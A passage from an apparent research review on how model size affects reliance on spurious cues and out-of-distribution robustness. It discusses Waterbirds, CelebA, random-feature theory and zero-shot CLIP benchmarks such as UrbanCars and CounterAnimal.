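|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 12.8 million | 5.6, 21.8, 86.1 | 71.7, 85.5, 89.3 | 77.6, 93.3, 93.9 |
| Vision transformer | 1.3 million | 5.6, 21.8, 86.1 | 41.8, 46.7, 44.6 | 71.1, 74.3, 71.9 |
| BiT | 12.8 million | 23.5, 42.5, 211 | 75.1, 77.5, 80.5 | 88.9, 92.2, 92.9 |
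| BiT | 1.3 million | 23.5, 42.5, 211 | 63.5, 64.9, 60.3 | 78.7, 80.8, 77.8 |

Worst-group accuracy rises with model size in both families when the pretraining set is larger, but with the smaller set, the largest model in each family does slightly worse than the middle one. Similarly, in the grid of models that Djolonga and colleagues trained, a larger ResNet gained most when it had plenty of data.

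Increasing the pretraining data helped far more than increasing the number of parameters. It doubled the largest vision transformer's worst-group accuracy from 44.6% to 89.3%, although the two versions also differed in how their training images were altered. The gain from size is partly due to one weak model. The smallest transformer couldn't fit all the Waterbirds training images even after the larger pretraining, and the larger transformers barely differ from one another in how often a new background changes their prediction.

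Ghosal and colleagues also found that larger models did better on CelebA after the larger pretraining, with worst-group accuracy rising from 88.6% to 94.1% for the transformers. Their task was to recognise grey hair instead of blond hair, and about a fifth of the grey-haired people were women. Counterexamples to the cue were therefore much more common than in the blond-hair task, so the result doesn't contradict the flat trend on the blond-hair task.

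Removing 90% of the waterbirds on land from the training set reduced a small BiT model's worst-group accuracy almost to chance. The accuracy of a vision transformer of similar size fell less sharply. Pretraining thus seems to help a model learn from rare examples, but the model still needs some of them in its training set.

### Retraining only the last layer

A model can fail on a rare group because it never learned the relevant features, or because its last layer gives them too little weight. Izmailov and colleagues distinguished between these causes by training networks with ERM, then refitting only the last layer on held-out images in which every group was equally common. They did this with 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, with widely varied architectures and pretraining methods.

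Before the refit, average accuracy predicted worst-group accuracy poorly. On Waterbirds, many models with different average accuracies had worst-group accuracies near 20%. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the best worst-group accuracy, 51%, although ConvNeXt XLarge, a much larger network, had a higher average accuracy. After the refit, worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with average accuracy on both datasets, and a ConvNeXt Large reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

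The stronger networks had therefore learned useful features of the bird or the hair, even when their predictions depended on the background or on gender. This suggests that greater reliance on misleading cues often comes from the last layer, and that a small amount of balanced data can correct it. The random-feature experiment on Waterbirds fits this explanation well, because all its models used the same ResNet-18 features and differed only in the classifier on top.

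The 78 models differ in much more than size, so these results can't isolate the effect of extra parameters. The refit also uses new examples from rare groups. The standard Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, which could account for some of the improvement.

Recent work on the last layer gives a reason why extra features can hurt. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, consider a linear classifier that separates its training data with the smallest possible weights. Such a classifier minimises

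Σ v_k² / λ_k,

where λ_k is the variance of the data in direction k, and v_k is the weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. A cue that varies a lot has a large λ_k, so using it costs little. Whitening the data, which rescales all the directions to the same variance and removes the correlations between them, takes away this advantage.

In their simulation, 1,000 training examples contained one true feature, one strong misleading cue and a varying number of noise features. With ERM, worst-group accuracy fell as the number of noise features grew, because the classifier could use them to memorise the examples that contradicted the cue. Extra features can therefore do harm under ERM too, at least when a model with fewer features would have done well. Whitening removed most of that harm. On Waterbirds, it raised the worst-group accuracy of a classifier on ResNet-50 features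 by 13.5 points, but on MultiNLI it made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues used a single main network for each of these datasets, so only the simulation shows the effect of adding features.

### From known cues to natural shifts

Waterbirds is a poor stand-in for natural shift. Its pictures are composites, and *SpurLens* (2025), a study of misleading cues in language models that accept images, warns that models may fail on them because they look artificial, whatever the background. Pretraining can also make the task too easy. Izmailov and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% by fitting only the last layer of a ResNet-50 whose features had never been trained on Waterbirds. The larger version of ImageNet has many of the same bird species among its classes. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a model learns features,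 especially after large-scale pretraining.

CelebA is closer to natural data, since its photographs are real and researchers didn't create the link between gender and hair colour. But worst-group error can still overstate the effect of an ordinary shift. Blond men make up 0.9% of the training photographs. Widening the upweighted ResNet-10 raised the error on them by at least 34 points, but at that share the increase adds only about 0.3 points to average error. If blond men made up 10% of a new dataset, it would add about 3.4 points.

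Results on one such dataset may not carry over even to another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared 22 training methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different settings. To find out why, they measured how much of a task's difficulty comes from the cue:

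K = log [P(worst group | upweighted model) / P(worst group | ERM model)].

The two probabilities are the ones each model assigns to the correct labels of the worst group's test examples. K is high if upweighting rare groups makes a model much better on them, and near zero if it makes little difference. K is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++.

The low value for MultiNLI suggests another explanation for the BERT results. Larger BERT models may have improved on the rare sentence pairs mainly because they were better at processing language in general, rather than because they relied less on negation words.

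Bell and colleagues also found a low K for DollarStreet, the set of photographs of household objects from many countries. Misleading cues therefore don't seem to be the main reason that classifiers struggle with that natural shift. Neither the harm on CelebA nor the benefit on Waterbirds reliably predicts how model size affects performance on DollarStreet.

Some natural datasets contain strong cues. In a collection of chest X-rays, most images of collapsed lungs also show a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment, so a model can do well by detecting the drain but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. Izmailov and colleagues trained 40 models on these X-rays and 40 on the FMoW satellite images, where the cue is the region of the world. On both datasets, models with better average performance tended to do better on the worst group, even before the last layer was refitted. The more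 erratic pattern on Waterbirds and CelebA may therefore be less common in natural data, though two datasets are too few to be sure.

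## Mathematical models of when extra parameters help or hurt

Experiments show that extra parameters help on some datasets and hurt on others, but trained networks differ in too many ways for experiments alone to explain why. In a mathematical model, every assumption is explicit and researchers can prove what follows from it. But these models are simpler than real networks, and most of the classifiers below have only one layer of trained weights on top of fixed features.

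### Why training can favour the cue

Sagawa and colleagues explain the harm they saw on CelebA and Waterbirds with a classifier simple enough to analyse by hand. Each example has a label y and a cue a, both either +1 or −1. In the majority of examples a = y, and in the minority a = −y. The input has three parts:

- a core feature, equal to y plus Gaussian noise of variance σ²_core
- a spurious feature, equal to a plus Gaussian noise of variance σ²_spu
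- N noise features, which contain no information about y or a and whose squares add up to about σ²_noise

The classifier is a logistic regression with one weight per feature, so the number of features, N, stands in for model size. When N is much larger than the number of training examples, some weight vector w classifies every training example correctly. Scaling up w then always lowers the training loss, but the predicted classes depend only on its direction.

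To see which direction training ends in, write w = c·u, where u has length 1, and let m_i = y_i(u·x_i) be the margin of example i. For large c, the logistic loss on that example is about exp(−c·m_i). If the example has a weight of q_i in the training objective, it contributes

q_i exp(−c·m_i) = exp(−(c·m_i − ln q_i)).

A weight of 52, like that of the blond men in the CelebA experiment, therefore has the same effect as lowering c·m_i by ln 52, or about 4. This matters while c is small, but c grows without limit as regularisation vanishes, and a fixed correction of 4 becomes negligible. The examples with the smallest margin then dominate the loss, and training converges to the direction that maximises the smallest margin. This maximum-margin solution is the same for any group weights, including the equal weights of ERM. Strong regularisation keeps c small, which may be why it reduced the damage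 in the experiments.

Finding the maximum-margin direction is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

With many noise features, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost at right angles. A classifier can therefore memorise an example by adding α times that example's noise vector to its weights w, which raises the example's own score by α·σ²_noise and barely changes any other. Raising the score by 1 takes α = 1/σ²_noise and adds α²·σ²_noise = 1/σ²_noise to ‖w‖². Each memorised example adds a similar amount, so the solution with the smallest ‖w‖ tends to memorise few examples.

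Sagawa and colleagues compare two extreme ways of fitting all the data. A classifier that ignores the core feature can fit the majority with the cue, but must memorise the minority. Their Proposition 1 states that some such classifier has

‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂·n_min/σ²_noise,

where n_min is the number of minority examples and the γs are positive constants. A classifier that ignores the cue must memorise the examples whose core feature is too noisy, and these occur in every group. By Proposition 2, every such classifier has

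‖w‖² ≥ γ₃·n/σ²_noise,

where n is the total number of examples. If the minority is a small enough share of the data, relying on the cue gives the smaller weights.

### Counting the memorised examples

A rough calculation that ignores the constants shows how the majority's share of the data can determine which feature requires less memorisation. Suppose there are 3,000 training examples and the core feature has a noise variance of 1. The core feature has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−1/σ_core) = Φ(−1), or about 15.9%, so a classifier that relies on it has to memorise about 476 examples. A classifier that relies on a nearly noiseless cue has to memorise the minority, which is 300 examples if the majority is 90% of the data and 600 if it is 80%. The two classifiers memorise the same number when the majority is about 84%, and above that the cue requires less memorisation.

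The noise in the core feature matters just as much:

| Noise variance of the core feature | Examples to memorise when using it | Cheaper feature at a 90% majority (300 to memorise) | Cheaper feature at an 80% majority (600 to memorise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 68 | Core | Core |
| 1 | 476 | Cue | Core |
| 4 | 926 | Cue | Cue |

The true thresholds will differ, because some examples are harder to memorise than others. For instance, the cue pushes a minority example towards the wrong answer, so the noise features must cancel that push as well as supply the margin. A real solution can also use both features at once.

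Collecting more data with the same mix doesn't help in this calculation. With ten times as many examples, the classifier would have to memorise ten times as many whichever feature it used, so the feature that needed less memorisation would still need less, as long as the classifier was large enough to memorise those examples.

Theorem 1 makes the argument rigorous for all classifiers that fit the data, including those that mix the two features. It requires:

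- a majority share of at least 1 − 1/2001, and at least 100 minority examples
- σ²_core ≥ 1
- σ²_spu ≤ 1/(16 log(100·n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples
- σ²_noise ≤ n_maj/600²

The maximum-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability, if there are enough noise features. A classifier trained with equal group weights and no noise features has a worst-group error below 1/4. The second result assumes unlimited data, a majority share of 1 − 1/2001, a core noise variance of 1 and a noiseless cue.

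These conditions are extreme. The majority must outnumber the minority by at least 2,000 to 1, whereas the rare groups in Waterbirds make up about 5% of the training images. With 100 minority examples, there must be at least 200,000 majority examples, and the noise variance of the cue can be at most about 0.004. These conditions guarantee harm, but harm can also occur without them. In a simulation with 3,000 examples and a 90% majority, Sagawa and colleagues found that the best small classifier had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large classifiers levelled off at around 55%.

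The theorem does not show that size is harmful under ERM. The small classifier does well only because the group weights make the cue uninformative, so that it relies on the core feature and gets about 16% of every group wrong. Without those weights, the log-odds it learns for y = +1 are

2·x_core + a·ln 2000.

The cue contributes 7.6 in one direction or the other, and the core feature rarely outweighs that. By this formula, the small classifier misclassifies about 99.7% of the minority. Under ERM, then, the small classifier does too badly on the minority for the large one to be much worse, which agrees with the experiments in which ERM did badly on rare groups at every model size.

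### Adding random features when only the inputs change

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) gives the most precise result in favour of size. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking inputs to labels does not. The task is regression, so the labels are numbers, and the error is the squared difference between prediction and truth.

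Inputs have d dimensions and follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ in training and Σ* in testing. The label is the same linear function of the input in training and testing, but the training labels have added noise. The model computes k random features of each input that stay fixed during training, and fits one weight to each feature by ridge regression (least squares plus a penalty on large weights). The results hold in the limit where d, k and the number of training examples n all grow in proportion. The model is overparameterised when k > n.

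Tripuraneni and colleagues also rank shifts by difficulty. In ordinary linear regression, for example, the test error is proportional to the average of r_i/λ_i, where λ_i is the variance of the training inputs along the i-th principal direction and r_i is the variance of the test inputs along the same direction. The model learns little about directions in which the training inputs hardly vary, so a test set that varies a lot in those directions is hard.

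Suppose that half the directions have a training variance of 1.5 and the other half 0.5. Without a shift, the average ratio of test to training variance is 1. If the two variances are swapped in the test data, the average rises to (0.5/1.5 + 1.5/0.5)/2 = 1.67. If the test variances are instead 1.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.73, and the shifted data are easier than the original. For random features, one shift counts as easier than another if the ratio of its r_i to the other's never falls as λ_i rises and its total test variance is no larger. Many pairs of shifts can't be ranked this way, because each is harder in some directions.

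The test error splits into bias, which is the error of the average prediction over all random draws of the data and features, and variance, which is how much predictions differ between draws. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove three things about adding features:

- Bias never increases, provided that training and test inputs have the same overall variance. (A weaker condition is also enough.)
- Variance never increases once k > n, in the limit where the ridge penalty vanishes.
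- Under the same two conditions on k and the penalty, the difference in error between a harder and an easier shift never increases either, again provided that the overall variances match.

Their formulas are long, but without a penalty and with k > n they reduce to a simple form:

E = C + A·n/(k − n).

C and A depend on the test distribution but not on k. The second term is very large when k is just above n, where the model has barely enough features to fit the data and small changes in the data change its predictions a lot. Adding features shrinks this term. In this regime, a larger model helps only by making predictions more stable, and adding features cannot reduce C.

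The same formula applies to familiar and shifted data, with different constants. Eliminating n/(k − n) from the two versions gives

E_OOD = E₀ + (A_OOD/A_ID)·E_ID,

where E₀ doesn't depend on k. Overparameterised models of every size therefore lie exactly on one line. If the overall variances match, the slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. On ImageNetV2, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted has a slope of 1.11, as one would expect of a hard shift, although that line relates accuracies instead of squared errors.

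Suppose E_ID = 0.2 + 0.3t and E_OOD = 0.5 + 0.6t, where t = n/(k − n) and the constants are invented. A model with twice as many features as examples has t = 1, and one with eleven times as many has t = 0.1.

| Features per training example | ID error | OOD error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Tripuraneni and colleagues describe this narrowing gap as enhanced robustness. But all three models satisfy E_OOD = 0.1 + 2·E_ID, so the larger ones have no effective robustness in the sense used for image classifiers. The theorem supports the second answer in the first section, that extra parameters move a model along the trend.

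The guarantees weaken outside these conditions. With fewer features than examples, the relation between the two errors is far from linear. Developers usually tune the ridge penalty on unshifted data, and adding features can then increase the error under a hard shift over a range of model sizes. Tripuraneni and colleagues did not find this increase in calculations where they tuned the penalty on the shifted data, but a developer may not have that data.

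### When the meaning of an input changes

The harmful and helpful results can both hold because they assume different kinds of shift. In the classifier with a cue, the probability of each label for a given input can change. Suppose the core feature is 0, and so uninformative, while a noiseless cue is +1. With a 90% majority, the label is +1 for 90% of such inputs in the training data, but for only half of them in new data where the cue is unrelated to the label. The regression model assumes covariate shift, which by definition leaves these probabilities unchanged, so it has no cue that can stop predicting the label.

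A larger model can still help when the labelling rule changes. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) studied random-feature models trained by empirical risk minimisation on two groups with identically distributed inputs but different labelling rules. Overparameterisation always reduced the error on the minority group. In linear regression it could increase that error, but adding parameters to a linear model requires adding input dimensions, which also changes the task.

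Even so, the minority error can stay very high. Suppose that 80% of the data follow one rule, the other 20% follow its opposite, and nothing in the input reveals the group. With unlimited data, least squares learns the weighted average of the two rules, which is 0.6 times the majority's rule. Its squared error on the minority is (1 + 0.6)² = 2.56 times the variance of the true signal. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1 on the same scale, so a model can improve with size and still do worse on the minority than this baseline.

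A model can also come to rely on a cue when the labelling rule stays fixed. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, consider labels that depend only on a core feature, with a second feature that is correlated with it in training. They measure reliance on the second feature by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one and checking whether the predictions still follow the original label. With enough data, linear regression without a penalty learns to ignore the second feature. With a ridge penalty, it still relies on that feature, because spreading weight over two correlated features gives a smaller sum of squared weights than putting it all on one.

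If the core feature and the cue each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the label equals the core feature, then the weights without a penalty are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the cue. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, they become 0.725 and 0.225.

The connection with size is that a very wide random-feature model makes nearly the same predictions as linear ridge regression with a penalty of

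λ_eff = (d/μ₁²)·(μ̃²/n + λ/k).

Here d is the full input dimension, λ is the explicit penalty, and μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function, which turns each random projection into a feature. Even if λ = 0, the effective penalty is positive, so an overparameterised model trained by ERM relies on the cue, whereas unpenalised linear regression would not.

But the part that remains when λ = 0 doesn't contain k, and the other part shrinks as k grows, so adding more features to a very wide model does not increase the effective penalty. The choice of activation function can matter more. In a simulation with no explicit penalty, Bombari and Mondelli found clear reliance on the cue with the common tanh function and almost none with a function closer to linear. Their proof assumes that k grows somewhat faster than n and covers only wide models, so it doesn't show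 how reliance changes between small and moderately large ones.

They also prove that, with enough data and a core feature that varies equally in all directions, the penalty that gives the lowest ID error lies in a range where reliance on the cue is positive and increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty only for familiar data may therefore get a model that uses the cue.

### Why classifiers of different sizes share a trend

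Random-feature regression explains a linear relation between squared errors. Miller and colleagues' separate explanation for accuracies doesn't involve model size.

There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, which gives an ID accuracy of

Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)).

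Under the shift, μ becomes αμ + βΔ and σ becomes γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. The signal changes in strength, the noise changes in size, and the class means move in a direction unrelated to anything the classifier learned. Substituting these into the formula and taking the probit of both accuracies gives

probit(OOD) = (α/γ)·probit(ID) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖).

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is at most of order 1/√d and classifiers lie close to a line of slope α/γ. The simulation used 100,000 dimensions, α = 0.7 and γ = 1. With these values, an ID accuracy of 95% corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 87.5%, regardless of how the classifier was trained. Nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line in the simulation, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

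In this account, extra parameters can improve θ and so raise ID accuracy, but they can't move a classifier off the line. The result assumes that Δ is independent of θ, and Miller and colleagues describe how a classifier can leave the line when it isn't. An adversary who knows θ can choose the Δ that does the most damage. Pretraining data may contain information about Δ, which could put a pretrained model above the line.

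The noise must also keep the same shape. When Miller and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 test images, the R² between ID and OOD accuracy was only 0.44 with noise that was the same in all directions, but 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images.

A misleading cue also breaks the independence condition, because the shift changes a feature that the classifier has learned to use. Suppose two features have unit noise, and each has a mean equal to the label (±1) in training. A classifier that uses only the first feature has an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%, while one that uses both equally has an accuracy of Φ(√2), or 92.1%. If the second feature's mean changes sign in new data, the first classifier still scores 84.1%, but the accuracy of the one that uses both features falls to 50%. Model size would affect robustness to such a shift if it changed how much weight the classifier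 put on the second feature. Whether a larger model would put more or less weight on that feature depends on how training chooses the weights.

### A possible benefit beyond the trend

A newer result suggests that larger models could have lower OOD error even when their ID error is almost the same. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also studies random features under an unchanged labelling rule. Each test input is a normal input plus a random shift independent of it. The model fits every training label exactly, including the noise.

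The conditions put the model in a regime known as benign overfitting. The model stores the label noise in the many directions in which inputs vary only slightly, and a new familiar input hardly overlaps with those directions, so the stored noise does almost no harm. A shifted input can overlap with them more. As n grows, the ID error approaches the best possible, while the excess OOD error stays above a constant multiple of

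σ²τ·(d/k + s),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise, τ the strength of the shift, and s the share of the input variance that lies in the low-variance directions. The upper bound also contains d/k, along with terms that don't shrink as features are added. Wider models spread the stored noise over more features, and Hao and colleagues conclude that this reduces the damage. Averaging several separately trained models has a similar effect.

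This would be a form of effective robustness, since every model with k ≥ d has nearly the same ID error. But the benefit may be modest. In both of Hao and colleagues' examples of inputs that meet their conditions, s is close to 1, so widening the model from k = d to an unlimited number of features only halves the lower bound. If the labels have no noise, the term that depends on k disappears.

The proof also assumes conditions that ordinary datasets don't meet. The number of training examples can be at most the fourth root of the input dimension, so 100 examples would require at least 100 million dimensions. Simulations with 40 examples and 40 dimensions fall well outside that range, yet OOD error still fell as the model widened. The effect may therefore be more general than the proof, but 40 dimensions are too few to show that it matters for image classifiers.

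In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) study a simplified language model that learns a regression task from examples in its prompt. They give a bound showing that the largest shift the model can tolerate grows at least as fast as the square root of the size of its attention heads, the units that combine information from different parts of the prompt. This is weaker evidence about natural shift, because the bound concerns the worst shift an adversary could choose. Head size also enters the proof through an assumption about how sensitivity falls as heads grow. The trained predictor they analyse is ordinary ridge regression, whose formula doesn't contain head size.

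### Learned features and pretraining

The biggest omission from this theory is that real networks learn their features. A random-feature model can only reweight randomly generated features, and in the limit that Tripuraneni and colleagues use, it can learn only linear functions of the input. A larger trained network may learn different and better features for recognizing a bird, and the proofs above don't account for that.

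Fixed features describe some experiments reasonably well, such as Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, but they poorly describe studies that replaced a small pretrained network with a large one. Bombari and Mondelli did train a two-layer network on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks. It relied on the cue even with almost no penalty, as their theory predicts for random features, but modern image classifiers have far more layers.

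These models also leave out pretraining, except for Cohen-Wang and colleagues' linear account of fine-tuning. That account takes the pretrained weights as given and doesn't describe how they improve with model size.

The memorisation argument offers one possible link between pretraining and size. If a larger pretrained network represents the bird more clearly, its core feature is less noisy. In the earlier example, lowering the noise variance from 1 to 0.25 made the model favour the core feature over the cue, even with a 90% majority. By the same rough calculation, this switch happens at a noise variance of about 0.37 for the 5% minority share in Waterbirds. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would fit Ghosal and colleagues' finding that larger networks did better on Waterbirds when they had plenty of pretraining data. Testing it would require measuring how noisy the core feature and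 the cue are in pretrained networks of several sizes.

The conjecture also inherits the assumption that a model relies on the cue because it is less noisy than the core feature, which Sagawa and colleagues themselves question. A model could rely on the cue even when the core feature is perfectly accurate, because the core feature is more complicated to compute. In that case, a clearer pretrained representation might help by making the core feature simpler, and counting memorised examples would not predict when.

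## Misleading cues in released image-text models

A zero-shot image-text model can learn misleading cues from the web, where polar bears usually appear on snow, though it can't pick them up from a dataset it never trained on. Two studies have tested whether larger models depend less on such cues. One found no benefit from size on its hardest test, while the other found a clear benefit.

### Size and worst-group accuracy in 194 models

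Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on three zero-shot tasks. They used ImageNet to measure ordinary accuracy and the blond-hair task from CelebA to test a single misleading cue, gender. The third task, UrbanCars, is to tell urban types of car, such as sedans, from rural types, such as pickups, and it has two misleading cues, the background and an added object. Its creators pasted each car onto an urban or rural background and added an object such as a traffic light or a cow. Car type, background and object can each be urban or rural, which gives eight groups of images.

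The table shows rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two measures. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they have no relation.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training examples | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
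| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

A model's size predicts its ImageNet accuracy well but barely predicts its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy doesn't predict it well either. Three models that score between 83% and 85% on ImageNet have worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

Larger models often also have more training data and smaller patches, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of size. Sarridis and colleagues therefore also compared models within their 11 matched groups, in which only the size of the image network varies. On average, the larger model of a pair was 2.63 points better on ImageNet, 0.56 points worse on CelebA and 4.22 points worse on UrbanCars.

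### Where the losses come from

The table lists all 11 groups, with scores in order from the smallest model to the largest. The last column is the difference in score between the largest and smallest models. Sizes increase from B to L, H, g and bigG, and g-opt is the largest size of SigLIP 2. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are Google's CLIP-like families, and CLIPA is a variant of CLIP.

| Family and training data | Image width | Sizes | ImageNet (%) | UrbanCars worst group (%) | UrbanCars change |
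|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | L, H, g, bigG | 75.2, 77.9, 77.5, 80.1 | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 | +5.6 |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl | 224 | L, H, bigG | 77.9, 79.5, 80.9 | 48.0, 26.8, 55.6 | +7.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp | 224 | L, H, bigG | 79.6, 81.5, 82.7 | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 | +5.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp | 336 | L, H, bigG | 80.3, 81.8, 82.9 | 58.4, 78.4, 58.4 | 0 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP 2 | 224 | H, bigG | 73.1, 79.9 | 46.1, 52.0 | +5.9 |
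| CLIP, MetaCLIP 2 | 378 | H, bigG | 82.3, 83.0 | 76.8, 31.2 | −45.6 |
| SigLIP, WebLI | 256 | B, L | 75.8, 80.4 | 61.6, 36.8 | −24.8 |
| SigLIP, WebLI | 384 | B, L | 78.5, 82.1 | 67.2, 56.8 | −10.4 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI | 256 | B, L, g-opt | 79.3, 82.3, 84.5 | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 | −32.0 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI | 384 | B, L, g-opt | 80.7, 83.2, 85.0 | 78.4, 38.4, 73.6 | −4.8 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI | 512 | B, L | 81.3, 83.5 | 77.6, 52.0 | −25.6 |

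The average of −4.22 covers 26 comparisons, because Sarridis and colleagues compared every pair of models within a group. The comparisons are not independent because they share models. The LAION ViT-H, with its unusually low 48.8%, appears in three of them. Larger size helped in 12 of the 26 comparisons, hurt in 13 and made no difference in one.

Counting each group once, from its smallest model to its largest, raises the average loss to 10.8 points. But all the losses are in the five SigLIP and SigLIP 2 groups and one MetaCLIP 2 group. Groups from the same family also overlap heavily, since the three SigLIP 2 groups share their training data and differ only in image width. The groups cover only six combinations of family and data. Larger models do somewhat better in three of them and, on average, much worse in the other three. Six combinations are too few to support a general claim that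 size hurts robustness.

The scores also don't rise or fall steadily. In the LAION group they drop by 24 points and then recover, while in both CLIPA groups the middle model is the best. Most of the scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which suggests 125 test images per group and a sampling error of up to about 9 points. The larger swings are well beyond that, so the models do seem to differ, but not in any simple relation to size. Another SigLIP model, SO400M, has a larger image network than the L model and the same training data. At a width of 384 pixels, SO400M scores 86.4% and L scores 56.8%, although SO400M also has slightly smaller patches.

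The prompts may explain some of these swings. Sarridis and colleagues used the template "a photo of a {subtype} car", which produces odd phrases such as "a photo of a truck car". If the wording biases a model towards "country" on every image, the model will do badly on some group of urban cars even if it ignores the background. With the 80 templates researchers normally use for ImageNet, the correlation between size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. This correlation is still weak, but with 194 models it would be statistically significant if the models were independent.

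The CelebA result is closer to no effect than to harm. In eight of the 11 groups of models, the largest model had lower worst-group accuracy than the smallest, but in seven of those eight the difference was about 3 points or less. The test set has so few blond men that differences this small could easily be due to chance.

UrbanCars images are also composites, like those in Waterbirds, so the results are only indirect evidence about natural shift.

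### One conflicting cue or two

Sarridis and colleagues also split the UrbanCars images by how many cues contradict the type of car. An urban car on a city street next to a traffic light has no contradicting cues, and one in the countryside next to a cow has two.

| Cues that conflict with the car type | Correlation with model size | Correlation with data size |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.52 | 0.53 |
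| Background only | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Other object only | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

They conclude that larger models seem to be better at using context, which helps when the context is right but is unreliable when the context is wrong. The table fits that explanation, but it doesn't show that larger models do worse on conflicting images. All the correlations are positive, so larger models tended to be more accurate even when both cues were wrong, though they gained less on those images.

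A misleading background alone barely weakens the correlation with model size, which falls mainly when the other object is misleading. This matters when comparing UrbanCars with tests where the background is the only cue.

### Real animals on unusual backgrounds

The study that favours size, *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), used such a test, made of real photographs. The researchers collected pictures of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they chose one background where a small CLIP model did well and one where it did badly. The dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 photographs in its easy set and 5,926 in its hard set. The small model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

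Wang and colleagues tested 28 CLIP models and measured how far accuracy dropped from the easy set to the hard one. They concluded that larger models are more robust and that more training data alone does not help. Six of the models, all trained on LAION's 2 billion pairs, also appear in the UrbanCars study:

| Model | CounterAnimal easy (%) | CounterAnimal hard (%) | Drop | UrbanCars worst group (%) |
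|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 | 66.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 67.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 72.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7 | 73.1 | 12.6 | 48.8 |
| ViT-g/14 | 86.8 | 73.3 | 13.5 | 70.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 78.4 |

The CounterAnimal drop shrinks by more than half from the top of the table to the bottom. UrbanCars accuracy also tends to rise with size, apart from a dip at ViT-H and a smaller one at ViT-g, and the largest model does best on both tests. So the two studies mostly agree about the model family they both tested. Much of the conflict comes from SigLIP and MetaCLIP 2, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

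The choice of metric explains some of the remaining difference between the two benchmarks. CounterAnimal scores are averages over 45 animals, so large changes in both directions can cancel out, whereas UrbanCars scores depend on one group. Results for individual animals in CounterAnimal are also erratic. Among models trained on LAION's 400 million pairs, the average drop was 20.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 17.6 for the larger ViT-L/14. But the larger model had the bigger drop for 19 of the 45 animals, including one where it dropped 67 points and the smaller model dropped 39.

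The tasks also differ. On CounterAnimal, models choose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so they need to tell similar species apart, which larger models generally do better. UrbanCars has only two possible answers and requires much less detailed knowledge, so better recognition can do less to offset a misleading cue.

### Is the smaller drop more than higher accuracy?

Like other robustness gaps, the drop in accuracy depends on how accurate a model is to begin with. One model that Wang and colleagues tested, which had trained on only 14 million pairs, dropped by 14.3 points. This was less than ViT-L/14's drop in the table, but only because the model recognised just 25.9% of the easy photographs.

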